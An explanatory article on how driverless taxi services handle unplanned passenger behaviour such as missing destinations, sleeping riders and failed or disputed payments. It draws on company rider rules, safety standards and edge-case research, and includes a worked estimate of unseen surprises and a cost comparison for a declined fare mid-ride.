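# How driverless taxis cope with unexpected passengers: refused payment, missing destinations and other unplanned behaviour

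## How a driverless taxi trip works, and what the driver used to do

A driverless taxi, or robotaxi, is a car that carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. The passenger books it through a phone app and rides to the chosen address. The car's hardware and software, together called the automated driving system, do all the driving. Companies running these services in the United States include Waymo (owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet), Zoox (owned by Amazon) and Tesla. In China, Baidu runs Apollo Go.

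Most of the public evidence comes from Waymo. In February, the company reported a fleet of 3,000 vehicles and over 400,000 rides a week (Waymo, 2026, *Advice, not control*). In September it began opening its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The newest ride figures cover only California, where state regulators' data show 1,528,823 Waymo rides in September, a state record and about 51,000 rides a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). At that volume, something a passenger does once in ten thousand rides happens about five times a day in California.

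Engineers class driverless taxis as Level 4 under J3016, a standard from SAE International, a professional body for vehicle engineers. The standard ranks driving automation from Level 0, where a human does all the driving, to Level 5, where the system can drive wherever a human could. A Level 4 system does all the driving within a stated set of conditions. If it cannot continue, it must bring the car to a stable stop, known as a minimal risk condition, without relying on anyone to take over the driving.

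The stated conditions are the operational design domain, meaning the places, roads, weather and times of day the designers built the system for. Waymo may stop taking requests in severe weather, according to its *Fully autonomous FAQs*. The J3016 definition lists geography, environment, time of day and features of the road and traffic, but only as examples. A company could therefore add conditions about passengers, such as a maximum of four or a requirement that all of them be awake, but these descriptions seldom cover the people in the car.

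Companies set requirements for passengers in a separate document, the rider rules. Waymo allows at most four riders, bars them from the driver's seat and requires seat belts throughout the trip. Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Rules* exclude children under 13. These rules are terms of service, so a passenger who breaks one does not take the car outside its operational design domain. The automated driving system may keep driving well while the trip goes wrong.

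### The stages of a ride

The service software (the app, dispatch and billing systems) records how far each ride has got. This record is called the trip state, and an ordinary ride passes through five states: booked, boarding, riding, arrived and ended. The names are chosen for convenience, but the conditions for moving from one state to the next follow fairly directly from the steps that companies give their riders.

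To book a driverless taxi, a passenger needs an account, a working payment method and a destination. According to Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026), customers of its two-seat car, which has no steering wheel or pedals, enter a destination inside the service area shown in the app, look at the estimated fare and waiting time, and confirm. Waymo's *Approved payment methods* explains that the company places a hold on the passenger's account for the price of the planned trip, then releases it after the ride and settles the final charge, which may differ if the passenger has changed the route. The passenger has therefore arranged payment and given a destination before the car arrives. According to Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025), passengers in Las Vegas and Foster City could also go to a pickup point and have a member of staff set up the ride.

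The car then drives to the pickup, though not always to the exact spot the passenger wanted. Waymo sends its cars to places they can best navigate, so the passenger may have a short walk. The car waits up to five minutes, or less on a busy road where it would block traffic. Tesla allows seven minutes, according to its general *Robotaxi* page. After that, either company may cancel the ride, and Waymo may charge a no-show fee.

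**Boarding.** Waymo passengers unlock the car from the app. The countdown stops when the passenger opens a door, according to Waymo's *Hailing your trip*. A Cybercab's door opens by itself when the car detects the phone of the person who booked. Both cars rely on a phone to let someone in, whereas a taxi driver would have looked at the person holding it.

Departure has the strictest conditions of the trip. Tesla's guide requires every passenger to fasten a belt and sit upright, with feet flat on the floor and the seat back less than 35 degrees from vertical. The doors and trunk must also be fully shut before anyone touches Start Ride on the screen. Tesla doesn't make clear whether the car can check posture or seat angle as well as belts. Zoox passengers also fasten their belts and press a start button, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Zoox Las Vegas robotaxi*. Motional, another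 developer, has described a design with one more check. The car would register the number of passengers and the state of the doors and belts, so that the software could compare the number of passengers with the number of fastened belts.

Waymo seems to have moved the seat belt check from a person to the car. When a reporter for Tech Brew (2021) forgot to buckle up, a member of Waymo's support staff came on the intercom and asked the reporter to do so. Axios (2026) advised riders in Miami that the car will not set off until they buckle up. The evidence for this change is limited to two journalists' accounts, and support staff may still step in when a rider is unbelted. They do call into the car, according to Waymo's instructions, if passengers have boarded but nobody presses Start Ride for a while.

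**Riding.** The state changes to "arrived" when the car has stopped at the destination. During the ride, Waymo and Tesla both let passengers change the destination in the app or ask the car to pull over. After a request to pull over, a Waymo car looks for a safe place to stop, and support staff may call to check that nothing is wrong, according to Waymo's *In-car features*. The boarding conditions still apply during the ride. Tesla warns that a Cybercab might pull over or cancel the ride if it detects improper seat belt use.

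**Arrived.** To end the trip, the passengers have to get out, take their things and leave the doors shut. In a Cybercab, the passenger opens the door, collects any luggage and completes the trip in the app, and the doors then close automatically. Tesla uses the cabin camera to check for dirt and lost property before the next ride. In Tesla's other robotaxis, the passengers shut the doors themselves, and Tesla warns in its rider rules that an open door may affect the car's ability to move.

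Passengers have a good reason to cooperate before departure, because the car won't leave with a door open or a seat belt unfastened. They lose that reason on arrival, when they already have the ride they paid for but the company still needs their cooperation.

**Ended.** With the cabin empty and the doors shut, the service software can settle the charge and send the car to someone else.

### Who has the driver's powers now

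The automated driving system, the service software and remote staff share the work a driver used to do. Remote staff give guidance to the driving system, which is called remote assistance, and provide rider support by talking to passengers and calling emergency services.

The automated driving system uses a detailed map and sensors that track vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians around the car. It controls steering, speed and braking, and chooses exactly where to stop. Signals from the doors and seat belts can keep the car from leaving, but they provide very little information about the people inside. A passenger with a fastened belt may be asleep, ill or in the wrong car.

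The service software keeps track of the passenger's account, payment method and destination, the time, and any buttons the passenger has pressed. It can assign a car, unlock it, charge for the ride or cancel it, but it has no part in steering. Some of this software may belong to a different company from the one that runs the car. For example, passengers can book some Waymo rides through Uber, and they then use Uber's app to unlock the car and open its trunk.

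In early 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote assistants, and the replies made it clearer what these staff can do. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), from a developer of driverless trucks, describes the usual arrangement, in which staff supply information or advice and the driving system acts on it only when it can do so safely. The replies from Waymo, Zoox, Motional, May Mobility and Nuro are similar on this point. According to Waymo's letter, its agents answer requests from cars rather than watching over particular ones. These requests range from checking whether a car is empty or clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Waymo also has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February it had used the tool only in training.

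Tesla gives its remote operators considerably more control. According to Tesla's letter to Markey, they can move the car a short way forward or back, lock and unlock its doors, restart its systems and change its destination. As a last resort, they can drive it directly, taking over at 2 mph or less and going no faster than 10 mph. According to the same letter, these operators also speak to riders who ask for help, so Tesla appears to make little distinction between remote assistance and rider support.

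Motional draws that line firmly. Its remote assistants receive only the feeds from exterior cameras and sensors, with no video or sound from the cabin. This is good for privacy, but an assistant helping a Motional car around a blocked lane cannot notice a passenger in distress. These are all the companies' own descriptions, written for a senator who had raised safety concerns. Waymo cites an outside audit of its programme in 2025, but none of the seven companies disclosed how often its staff step in.

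Rider support staff can see the passenger better than other staff can, but they have the least control over the car. Waymo uses its cabin cameras to help in emergencies, check that riders are following the rules, and look for mess and forgotten belongings. It records sound only while the passenger is speaking with support. During a call, a Tesla representative may look through the cabin camera, and Tesla's system may also send a short audio recording when it detects a safety event. Support staff can talk to the passenger through the car's speakers. After a collision, Waymo also sends a roadside team and contacts the emergency services.

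### The jobs that nobody wrote down

Taxi drivers did many jobs besides driving. The Autopian's *Robotaxis Are Ending Up With Disgusting Interiors And Sleeping People*, a commentary on reporting by Bloomberg, argues persuasively that many of these jobs were not obvious until the driver had gone. Most of them have since been reassigned. The article overstates how closely passengers are monitored, however. It describes them as under remote observation by camera and microphone, which does not match Waymo's account of when it records sound.

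| The driver's job | Who has it now | How they do it |
|---|---|---|
| Asking where to go | Service software | The passenger enters a destination before the car comes |
| Finding a place to pull in | Automated driving system | It picks a spot that the car can reach |
| Collecting the fare | Service software | A payment method on file, with the final charge after the ride |
| Checking belts | Automated driving system, sometimes rider support | The car stays put, or a voice asks |
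| Shutting a door | The passenger, a motor or a hired helper | It depends on the car |
| Refusing a passenger | Service software, then rider support | Account rules beforehand, cabin cameras afterwards |
| Discouraging mess | Service software | A cleaning fee |
| Waking a sleeper | Rider support, then emergency crews | A voice in the cabin, then a visit |
| Judging illness | Rider support, then emergency crews | Camera and conversation, then an examination |

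The jobs near the top of the table were easy to transfer from the driver. Entering an address and paying by card were already routine for anyone who had used a ride-hailing app, and they change little without a driver.

The older cars cannot shut their own doors, so Waymo pays people to come out and close them. InsideEVs, citing an interview in the Washington Post, describes a towing-company owner in Inglewood, California, who does up to three such jobs a week and once freed a robotaxi by removing a seat belt caught in its rear door. Motorised doors like the Cybercab's should eliminate most of these jobs.

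The driver's ability to refuse passengers is harder to replace. A driver could see that the person at the kerb was eleven years old, or violently drunk, or one of a party of six, and could decline before anyone got in. The service software can reject a bad card or a suspended account. Waymo requires people to be 18 to ride alone, with exceptions for teenagers' accounts in Phoenix and Nashville, but the age on an account is that of the person who registered it, who may not be the person getting in. If the wrong person gets in, the company can't find out until after the door has opened, and would then have to get them out of the car to refuse the trip.

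Illness is even harder to handle without a driver. A driver could turn round, speak to a slumped passenger, shake their shoulder and judge roughly whether they were asleep, drunk or seriously ill. A remote support agent can only watch on camera and talk through a loudspeaker. The Autopian reports that when a passenger does not answer, remote staff have to treat the case as a medical emergency because they cannot rule one out.

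The driver also knew the fare, the address and the state of the passenger. If a passenger was unwell, the driver could ignore the fare and the address and head for a hospital without asking anybody. In a driverless taxi, the service software handles the fare and the address, the automated driving system steers, and rider support can see the passenger, so the same decision depends on messages passing between them.

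## What makes a passenger's action unanticipated

Those messages help only in the situations they were designed for. When a passenger does something outside the design, people tend to call it an edge case, whatever went wrong. The term can cover at least five different problems, which need different fixes. A company might need more training data, a smaller service area, a clearer sign in the cabin or a single new rule in its software.

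### Five different problems

An out-of-distribution input differs statistically from the data that developers used to train a learned model. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the engineer Phil Koopman imagines a car whose training data come only from dry days and wet days. A frozen road is unlike anything in those data. A damp road falls between the two groups, and the model may arbitrarily treat it as completely dry or completely wet. Similarly, if developers trained a model to spot people in cabin images, and nearly all the images showed adults sitting upright, it might fail to detect a passenger lying flat on the back seat.

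An edge case is a situation that developers did not cover, or barely covered, when they designed or trained a system. It can be a normal event that happens too rarely to appear in the training data. Koopman compares such data to a million Powerball tickets, which probably include no grand prize even though the grand prize is a normal part of the game. An edge case can also be common in the world. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its developers had not trained it in rain or near construction sites.

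Koopman goes further and argues that any mistake by a driverless car whose equipment is working properly is an edge case by definition, because the car must have had too little training for it. That makes sense for a learned driving system, but it is less useful for the service software, which has to apply the company's rules on fares, waiting times and cancellations, because more training data would not supply a rule that nobody wrote.

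A situation is outside the operational design domain when it breaks one of the domain's stated conditions, and the taxi then usually refuses the trip or ends it safely. Those conditions seldom mention passengers, so nearly everything passengers do happens inside the domain. A passenger could ask for an address beyond the service area, but the app can reject that request before the car moves.

Reasonably foreseeable misuse is a term from ISO 21448, an international standard on the safety of intended functions. This standard covers hazards that arise when a system behaves as specified but the specification or the technology is inadequate, while the older ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a system departs from its specified behaviour. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) explain in *STEAM & MoSAFE* that misuse here means use the manufacturer did not intend, which can trigger dangerous behaviour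 by the car or make that behaviour harder to control.

Passenger "misuse" may be the fault of the design rather than of a careless passenger. For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) inspected the emergency instructions in Chinese robotaxis. According to a safety video, passengers should press a door-release button in an emergency, but according to a sign on the door, they should pull the handle twice. Anyone who compared the two could predict that a frightened passenger would sometimes do the wrong thing.

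The last problem is a gap in the requirements, where the system perceives the action correctly but has no rule for it. Under ISO 21448, a missing rule is an insufficiency of specification, as is a braking level that is too weak for the situation. The standard separates these from performance insufficiencies, such as an object detector that misses too many obstacles. The passenger's action is then a triggering condition, the standard's term for something that activates a weakness already present in the system.

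Deng and He recorded what may be a real example. One of them got into a robotaxi that gave repeated reminders to buckle up, then set off before the belt was fastened. Other cars in the study would not start with the belt unfastened. This car had evidently detected the open belt. Perhaps nobody had written a rule linking the belt to departure, or perhaps the company had decided that a reminder was enough, but a passenger cannot tell which.

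ISO 21448 deals only with unreasonable risk of harm. A passenger who leaves without paying usually endangers nobody, so a company could follow the standard and still have no rule for an unpaid fare.

### A robot taxi in the cinema, a sleeper and a birth

The Johnnycab, a robot taxi in *Total Recall* (1990), has a mechanical driver in a peaked cap. The cab can drive itself but needs the passenger to supply a destination, according to Jalopnik's *I Have Important New Questions About The Johnnycabs In Total Recall*. The hero, Douglas Quaid, jumps into one to escape men with machine guns, rips out the robot, grabs a joystick and speeds away. The cab somehow continues to calculate the fare, and when he later leaves without paying, it tries to run him over.

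Ruthless Reviews' *The Unsung* adds that the robot was trying to get a destination from Quaid when he attacked it. The page is a weak source for details because it wrongly sets the chase on Mars instead of Earth, but the detail about the destination fits Jalopnik's description of how the cab works.

The cab's failure to handle a missing destination looks like a gap in its requirements. The robot can talk to Quaid, so it has registered a passenger, and he has boarded on an ordinary city street. Although few passengers are chased by gunmen, it is easy to imagine others who want to leave first and choose an address later. A human driver would pull away and ask again round the corner, but the cab seems to have no equivalent rule.

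Quaid's use of the joystick is a clearer case of foreseeable misuse. Jalopnik reasonably asks why a passenger can reach a working joystick without a maintenance key.

The unpaid fare is harder to classify. Fare dodging is common enough that the cab's designers must have known about it. TechFinitive's *Hailing Total Recall's robot taxi* points out that the attack on Quaid could be a pre-programmed response or a fault caused by the damage he did. In the first case, the cab followed a monstrous rule for unpaid fares. In the second, it departed from its specified behaviour, which would fall under ISO 26262. An investigator of a real incident would need the company's written requirements to tell which had happened.

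A passenger sleeping through the arrival is easy to foresee, but the service software may still have no rule for it. The car is inside its operational design domain, and its sensors may correctly register someone in the seat, but the software cannot end the ride and send the car to another customer while the cabin is occupied. A rule such as playing a message and then calling rider support would close this gap. A cabin system that cannot tell sleep from unconsciousness would still have a performance insufficiency, which another rule would not fix.

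Few taxi trips involve a birth, but people in labour take taxis to hospital and some babies arrive on the way. This is hardly misuse, since people often book taxis to get to hospital. The data used to train any cabin model probably doesn't include newborns. A birth can also disrupt rules that usually work well, because the car now carries a second passenger who never boarded and has no seat belt. If a passenger in labour unbuckled in a Cybercab, the car might pull over or cancel the ride under a rule meant for carelessness. It would have detected the unfastened belt correctly and followed its instructions, perhaps with a bad result. A specification can therefore be insufficient because it contains a wrong rule, as well as because it lacks a necessary one.

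| | No destination (film) | Unpaid fare (film) | Sleeper on arrival | Birth during the ride |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution input | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible, if the training data had few sleepers | Likely |
| Edge case | Yes | Doubtful | Depends on the design | Yes |
| Outside the operational design domain | No | No | No | No |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | Doubtful | Yes | Yes, though often innocent | No |
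| Gap in the requirements | Yes | Unclear | Only if no rule covers an occupied car after arrival | Probably |

People could have foreseen every event in the table, but to handle one, a developer has to turn it into a condition the system can detect and an action it can take. Deng and He's interviews include more everyday examples. One rider wanted to stop for a bottle of water or to collect a friend. He could easily have asked a human driver, but he could not do this in the robotaxis he had used. Another got out beside 200 metres of guardrail because he could not ask the car to go a little further.

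Anyone who has taken a taxi could have listed these requests, and the companies may have done so. Stopping for water requires a legal place to wait, a price for the waiting time and a plan for passengers who don't come back. A company might sensibly choose to postpone that work, but a passenger who asked to stop would still experience the request as unanticipated.

### Why nobody can finish the list

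One remedy is to record every surprise and write a rule for it until the surprises stop. Whether this works depends on how many kinds of surprise there are, which can matter more than how often surprises occur.

Suppose passengers can surprise a robotaxi service in 1,000 different ways, and each way occurs once in 10 million trips. These numbers are invented. Added together, the surprises occur once in 10,000 trips. After 10 million trips, which would take about six and a half months at the rate of Waymo's September rides in California, each kind has occurred once on average. Some have occurred two or three times and others not at all. The chance that a particular kind has never occurred is:

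(1 − 1/10,000,000)^10,000,000 ≈ 0.37

So about 370 of the 1,000 kinds are still unseen. Even if the company has perfectly fixed every kind it has met, a surprise will occur about once in 27,000 trips. Bringing the unseen share down to 1% would take about 46 million trips, or two and a half years at the same rate.

Now suppose there are only ten kinds of surprise, which together still occur once in 10,000 trips. After 10 million trips, each kind will have occurred about 100 times, and the company will almost certainly have seen them all. With 100,000 kinds, it will have seen only about 1% of them, so half a year of perfect repairs will have made almost no difference.

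| Kinds of surprise | Each kind occurs once in | Average sightings of each kind after 10 million trips | Share still unseen | Rate of surprises after perfect fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 trips | 100 | Practically none | Practically zero |
| 1,000 | 10 million trips | 1 | 37% | 1 in 27,000 trips |
| 100,000 | 1 billion trips | 0.01 | 99% | 1 in 10,100 trips |

The example adapts one about road testing from *Software Risk and Autonomy*, which Koopman (2018) presented at a NASA workshop. He assumed one unsafe surprise per million miles and a billion miles of testing. If there were 100 kinds of surprise, the testers would meet each about ten times and could, with luck, fix them all. If there were 100,000 kinds, they would meet only 1% of them, and fixing those would increase the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

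A distribution has a heavy tail when it contains so many rare kinds of event that together they are common. Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail" on his slide, and the question is still open for passengers, because nobody outside the companies knows whether real robotaxi services are more like the example with ten kinds or the one with 100,000.

A company could use its own records to estimate the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind, without knowing how many kinds exist. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once divided by the total number of surprises so far. In the 1,000-kind example, the company would have logged about 1,000 surprises, and roughly 370 kinds would have occurred exactly once, so the estimate is about 37%. In the ten-kind example, no kind has occurred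 only once, so the estimate is zero.

The company needs to decide what counts as a kind of event. If it files sleep, drunkenness and a diabetic coma together as "passenger does not respond", it will have fewer kinds seen only once, and so a lower estimate, than if it files them separately. The estimate also assumes that future passengers will behave like past ones, which is doubtful when a service enters a new city or introduces a new car. Outsiders cannot make the calculation because they do not have the company's records.

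Ordinary acts can be unanticipated in combination. Koopman gives the example of a person with a hand on a pole that carries a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the person is a pedestrian and the car may go once the way is clear. If the person is holding the pole up, they are a construction worker and the car must wait for the sign to turn. A training set could contain plenty of people, poles and stop signs without preparing the car to tell these two cases apart.

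Ordinary acts can also be unanticipated in combination. For example, two friends are sharing a ride, and the one who booked it asks the car to pull over and gets out while the other is asleep. The service might have one rule for early stops and another for sleeping passengers, but it might still be unclear who can choose the next destination, who pays for the trip there, and whose phone rider support should call.

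Twenty yes-or-no facts about a ride, such as whether the belt is fastened or the phone works, give just over a million possible combinations. Most need no special treatment. A dead phone, for example, makes no difference to a fastened belt. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a forum post, is therefore too pessimistic for passengers when it argues that long-tail problems differ from one another, so fixing one does not fix the rest. But someone still has to work out which combinations matter, and a list of single acts will not show that.

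The same discussion includes the objection that real tails must end somewhere. An insurance company, for instance, can lose only so much even if every building it covers burns down. The harm passengers can do is presumably limited too, but that does not reduce the number of things they might try.

### When no driver is watching

Taxi companies have more than a century of experience with passengers, nearly all of it with a driver in the car. The Autopian argues that most people are much less likely to leave a mess when a driver is present. If so, records from ordinary taxis would underestimate some problems in driverless ones. Those records would be out of distribution for driverless taxis, as sunny-day driving data are for a car in the rain.

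Deng and He provide the best evidence here on how riders feel. In October and November 2025 they interviewed 18 people in China who had recently ridden in robotaxis, in calls that averaged 56 minutes. They also took 22 rides themselves. Several interviewees described the cabin as a semi-private space where they could relax. They enjoyed choosing the music and temperature without asking anyone. One felt freer to speak her mind than with a driver because "this is the car I ordered". Another, who called himself an introvert, said he could "do whatever I want" inside.

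The interviewees also knew about the cameras. The man who felt free to do whatever he wanted also described the cabin as a public space where nobody would do anything very private. Another rider avoided saying anything personal because he expected the car to record it. A third wrongly believed that the camera was only for calls and did not record. A camera can restrain only passengers who know what it does, so two people in identical cars may behave quite differently. Some riders also found recording less intrusive than a person sitting in front of them.

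This is good evidence that some riders feel freer without a driver, but weak evidence that they behave worse. The interviewees were between 19 and 29 years old, and 16 of the 18 had used Baidu's Apollo Go. The researchers found them through social media and personal contacts, and asked them directly whether a robotaxi felt like a private space. The freedom interviewees described was mostly about conversation, music and air conditioning. The researchers also found rubbish and unpleasant smells in several cars on their own rides, but they did not compare these cars with ordinary taxis. A fair test would be to count the same behaviour on similar trips with and without a driver.

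Some problems may become less common without a driver. Interviewees liked having no one to argue with over the windows or an extra charge for a long journey. Since some surprises become more likely and others less likely, experienced taxi drivers can't list the likely ones from memory alone.

The absence of a driver can also change what a worried passenger does. On one ride, a researcher became frightened because the car was driving unusually slowly. The researcher wanted to stop it and get out but could not find an emergency button. Eventually the researcher noticed a phone icon on the screen, and a remote safety driver then stopped the car. Someone who missed the icon might have tried the door. A driver could have prevented that by explaining the slow speed, so designers of driverless cars have one more passenger action to plan for.

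### Can a fleet learn its way out?

According to Koopman, developers have traditionally hoped to solve edge cases by collecting enough driving data to eventually capture them all. TechFinitive describes a version of this approach at Motional, whose robotaxis contact remote staff when they meet something unusual, such as a flooded street or a mattress that has fallen off a truck. Motional says machine learning then helps the whole fleet handle similar encounters. The article gives no figures on how well this works, and both examples concern the road rather than passengers.

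The invented example partly supports the developers. In the 1,000-kind service, perfect fixes over 10 million trips removed 63% of the surprises, a reduction passengers would notice. Real kinds of surprise also vary in frequency, and a fleet meets the common ones first, so its early fixes are likely to bring the greatest benefit. A larger fleet also reaches 10 million trips sooner.

Koopman thinks the strategy fails because the number of edge cases is practically infinite, especially counting combinations and local customs, and because retraining may not fix the ones developers find. He cites a March 2026 Wired article about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that end-to-end learning, in which a single learned system handles most of the steps from sensor data to driving decisions, makes unwanted behaviour hard to correct,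 but he labels this as speculation.

His *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) made the related argument that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing might never make a car safe enough, because there could be too many rare surprises. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, add that failures in a fleet are not independent, because every car has the same software defects, so large totals of test miles can give false comfort. Shared software also means that developers can send a successful repair to every car at once.

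The two sides disagree mainly about how much risk remains after a fleet has learned what it can. Koopman wants companies to fix an edge case the first time they see it, and ISO 21448 also includes a search for new problems after cars enter service. Koopman accepts that a company doesn't need to catch everything, only enough that the remaining risk is tolerable. He thinks that is at least a decade away, if it is possible at all. Until then, he expects services to depend on remote staff, and he sets demanding conditions for that help to be safe.

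Koopman is writing about driving, and his two objections apply less strongly to passengers. Retraining is less of a problem when the fault is a missing rule in the service software, because a programmer can write the rule and test it directly. There is also often more time to respond. A car that has already parked with a sleeping passenger can wait for a person to decide what to do, but it can't wait when a child runs into the road.

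The number of possible surprises is still a problem, and some will happen at the same time. Koopman warns that a power cut could leave many robotaxis needing help at once. A mobile network failure might also leave many passengers needing help at once if they rely on an app to change or finish their trips.

Companies can reduce the problem by designing for classes of events. Koopman's 2018 summary recommends using observed cases to imagine wider classes of unusual situations. A single procedure for any passenger who does not respond would cover sleep, drunkenness and illness, as well as causes the company has never encountered, but it would also send an ambulance to some passengers who only needed to be woken.

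## A passenger who does not pay

Taxi drivers often learned only at the end of a ride whether the passenger could pay. App-based services avoid most of this risk by arranging payment before the car arrives, so an unpaid fare is one of the easier surprises to plan for. Some payments still fail, and the company then has to decide what to do with a passenger who may be in the middle of a ride.

### Paying before the ride, and paying after it

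Holds like Waymo's are common among app-based services. The bank sets aside the quoted fare, which reduces what the passenger can spend, but no money moves until the company makes its final charge. According to Uber's *What is an Authorization Hold?* (2022), Uber charges only the actual fare if it is lower than the hold. Uber declines the trip if there isn't enough money for the hold (Uber, 2022). With some cards, it may charge the full quoted price before the ride is over and refund any difference.

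Under Waymo's terms of service (2023), each ride request authorises Waymo to charge the passenger's card for the fare and any cancellation and cleaning fees. According to Waymo's *Trip pricing*, an unexpected detour by the car does not change the fare, although a new destination can.

Some Chinese robotaxi services collect the fare after the ride. WeRide, for example, sends a bill once the passenger has got out and allows eight hours to pay it, according to its *User Service Agreement*. If the passenger doesn't pay, WeRide may suspend or end its service to them. It may also charge a fee to people who repeatedly miss their pickups, and block their bookings until they pay it.

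The ride-hailing company DiDi has used the same order for cars with drivers. DiDi's *支付接口* ("payment interface"), a document for outside developers with notes from 2017 and 2018, lists an error for any attempt to pay before the trip has ended. Baidu does not appear to have published the billing terms for Apollo Go, the largest Chinese driverless taxi service, so it is unclear which method Apollo Go uses.

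A company that bills afterwards needs a way to collect from people who have already left. GO, a Japanese taxi app, refuses to send another car to a customer with an unsettled payment, according to its *Incomplete payment / Payment error*. The customer can settle right after getting out, the next time they open the app, or from their ride history. Hopp, another ride-hailing app, lets the customer's balance go negative and adds the debt to the next order, according to its *I have an unrecognized charge*. Hopp's approach is gentler, but it recovers nothing from someone who never orders again.

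### What a hold does not prevent

A declined card is poor evidence that a passenger is dishonest. Waymo names mistyped ZIP codes and card security codes as the most common causes of payment errors. GO's *Cases in which an unsettled payment occurs* lists communication errors alongside insufficient balances. A hold on the card reveals most of these problems before the passenger boards. A decline during the ride is more likely when the company bills afterwards or asks the bank for more than the original hold.

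If a passenger changes the destination and the price rises, the first hold is too small. The payments policy of Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since closed, allowed it to ask the bank for a new authorisation when a passenger changed the destination, to ensure that the ride cost would be covered (Cruise, 2022). Uber may try a second hold for the full new fare, and if that fails, it may split the bill into two receipts.

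A second hold can fail even when the passenger has enough money. Suppose the first hold was $20 and the new fare is $35. If the company asks for the full $35 before it releases the $20, the passenger needs $55 available, so someone with $50 in the bank would look unable to pay. Mobi by Rogers' *Why was I charged $15 when I haven't taken a ride yet?* describes a tidier method for hired bicycles. Mobi holds $15 at the start, and if the fees go above that, it cancels the hold and charges the full amount.

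**A stolen or borrowed account.** Waymo forbids passengers to let anyone else use their accounts and asks them to report unauthorised use promptly. WeRide's terms are stricter, holding account owners responsible for everything done through the account, whether or not they allowed it. Such terms help a company in a dispute with a careless customer, but they don't protect it when a card is stolen. The card's owner can dispute the fare with the bank, which may take the money back from the company weeks after the payment seemed to succeed. American law limits the owner's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50.

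Stronger identity checks make stolen accounts harder to use. After taking rides in early 2025, the legal scholar Smith wrote in *Comparing Robotaxis* that Apollo Go required a Chinese phone number and identity card. This also kept foreign visitors from ordering rides.

**A passenger who never had an account.** Waymo's terms require the account holder to be present for the whole ride, and Tesla does not let customers book for another person, but a customer can still hand a friend an unlocked phone. Avride's *Terms of Service* allow for passengers who ride on someone else's account through another company's app, and make the account holder responsible for telling them the rules. If the card fails on such a ride, the app will probably alert the account holder instead of the passenger, who may not know that anything is owed or be able to add another card.

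Sometimes the passenger has good reason not to pay. When many Apollo Go cars stopped working in Wuhan, one passenger was stranded on an elevated road until traffic police rescued her. She said Baidu still charged her the full fare, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. This is one passenger's account, but it shows why a company shouldn't treat every unpaid bill as evasion.

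Formal ways to contest a charge are out of proportion to a taxi fare, so most people disputing $15 would sensibly call customer support or their bank. Tesla's *FSD (Supervised) Rideshare Terms of Service*, which cover its rides with a safety driver, require written notice of a dispute and then 60 days for the two sides to resolve it. After that, the passenger can pay a filing fee to start arbitration or go to a small claims court.

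### Charges that arrive after the ride

A hold for a $20 fare does not cover the cost of cleaning vomit off a seat. Tesla charges $50 for a moderate mess, such as spilled food, and $150 for a severe one, such as bodily waste or smoking, according to its page *Get Support With Robotaxi*. *Tesla Will Charge You $150 If You Puke In A Robotaxi* (Stumpf, 2025) reported the introduction of these fees in December 2025. Tesla notifies the passenger by email and adds the fee to the receipt, and the passenger can dispute it by phone.

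Waymo charges passengers less for a mess if they report it themselves. The fee is $50 if they report it during the ride and $100 for a first unreported mess. For later unreported messes, Waymo charges up to the full cost of cleaning and may take action on the account. A passenger thinking only of money would report a first mess if the chance of being caught seemed above 50%, because the expected charge for not reporting it would then be more than $50. The discount therefore depends on passengers believing that Waymo will find the mess and trace it to them.

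It can be difficult to trace who dirtied a car, and a passenger who gets in after somebody else has made a mess and says nothing may receive the bill. Under Waymo's terms, if a passenger doesn't report damage and a later one does, the company may conclude that the first passenger caused it, unless it determines that someone else did. Passengers therefore have good reason to report a dirty car as soon as they get in. DiDi's *I was charged a Cleaning Fee by the driver* sets a clearer standard of proof for its human drivers, who must submit photographs and a cleaning receipt, and the passenger can then appeal. A robotaxi company could provide similar photographs from its cabin cameras, but Tesla's support page doesn't mention giving passengers any.

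These charges can also fail, and by then the passenger has left. The company can try the card again, send a bill or suspend the account, but it no longer has to decide what to do about the ride.

### A $20 ride that becomes a $35 ride

A failed payment is harder to handle when the passenger is still in the car. Suppose a company places a $20 hold on a passenger's card, the passenger extends the ride, raising the fare to $35, and the bank declines the extra $15. The company could finish the longer ride and bill the passenger later, refuse the extension and continue to the original address, or stop the car early and ask the passenger to get out.

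To compare the costs, suppose that the company eventually collects half of its late bills, that each support call uses $5 of staff time, and that an early stop comes when the passenger has used $26 worth of the longer ride. These figures are invented.

| | Finish and bill later | Refuse the extension | Stop early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fare not covered by the hold | $15 | $0 | $6 |
| Average loss after collecting half | $7.50 | $0 | $3 |
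| Staff time | None, if billing is automatic | None, or $5 if the passenger calls | $5 |
| Total cost to the company | $7.50 | $0 to $5 | $8 |
| Risk to the passenger | Low: arrives at the chosen place | Usually low: arrives at the place first chosen | Highest: left somewhere unplanned |

Stopping early costs slightly more than finishing, even before anyone counts the risk to the passenger. The result depends on how many late bills the company collects. If r is the share it collects, the two options cost the same when:

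15(1 − r) = 6(1 − r) + 5, so r = 4/9, or about 44%

Finishing the trip is cheaper when the collection rate is above 44%. Below that, stopping is cheaper, but never by much. Even if the company collected nothing, stopping and leaving the passenger at the roadside would cost $11, only $4 less than the $15 cost of finishing the trip.

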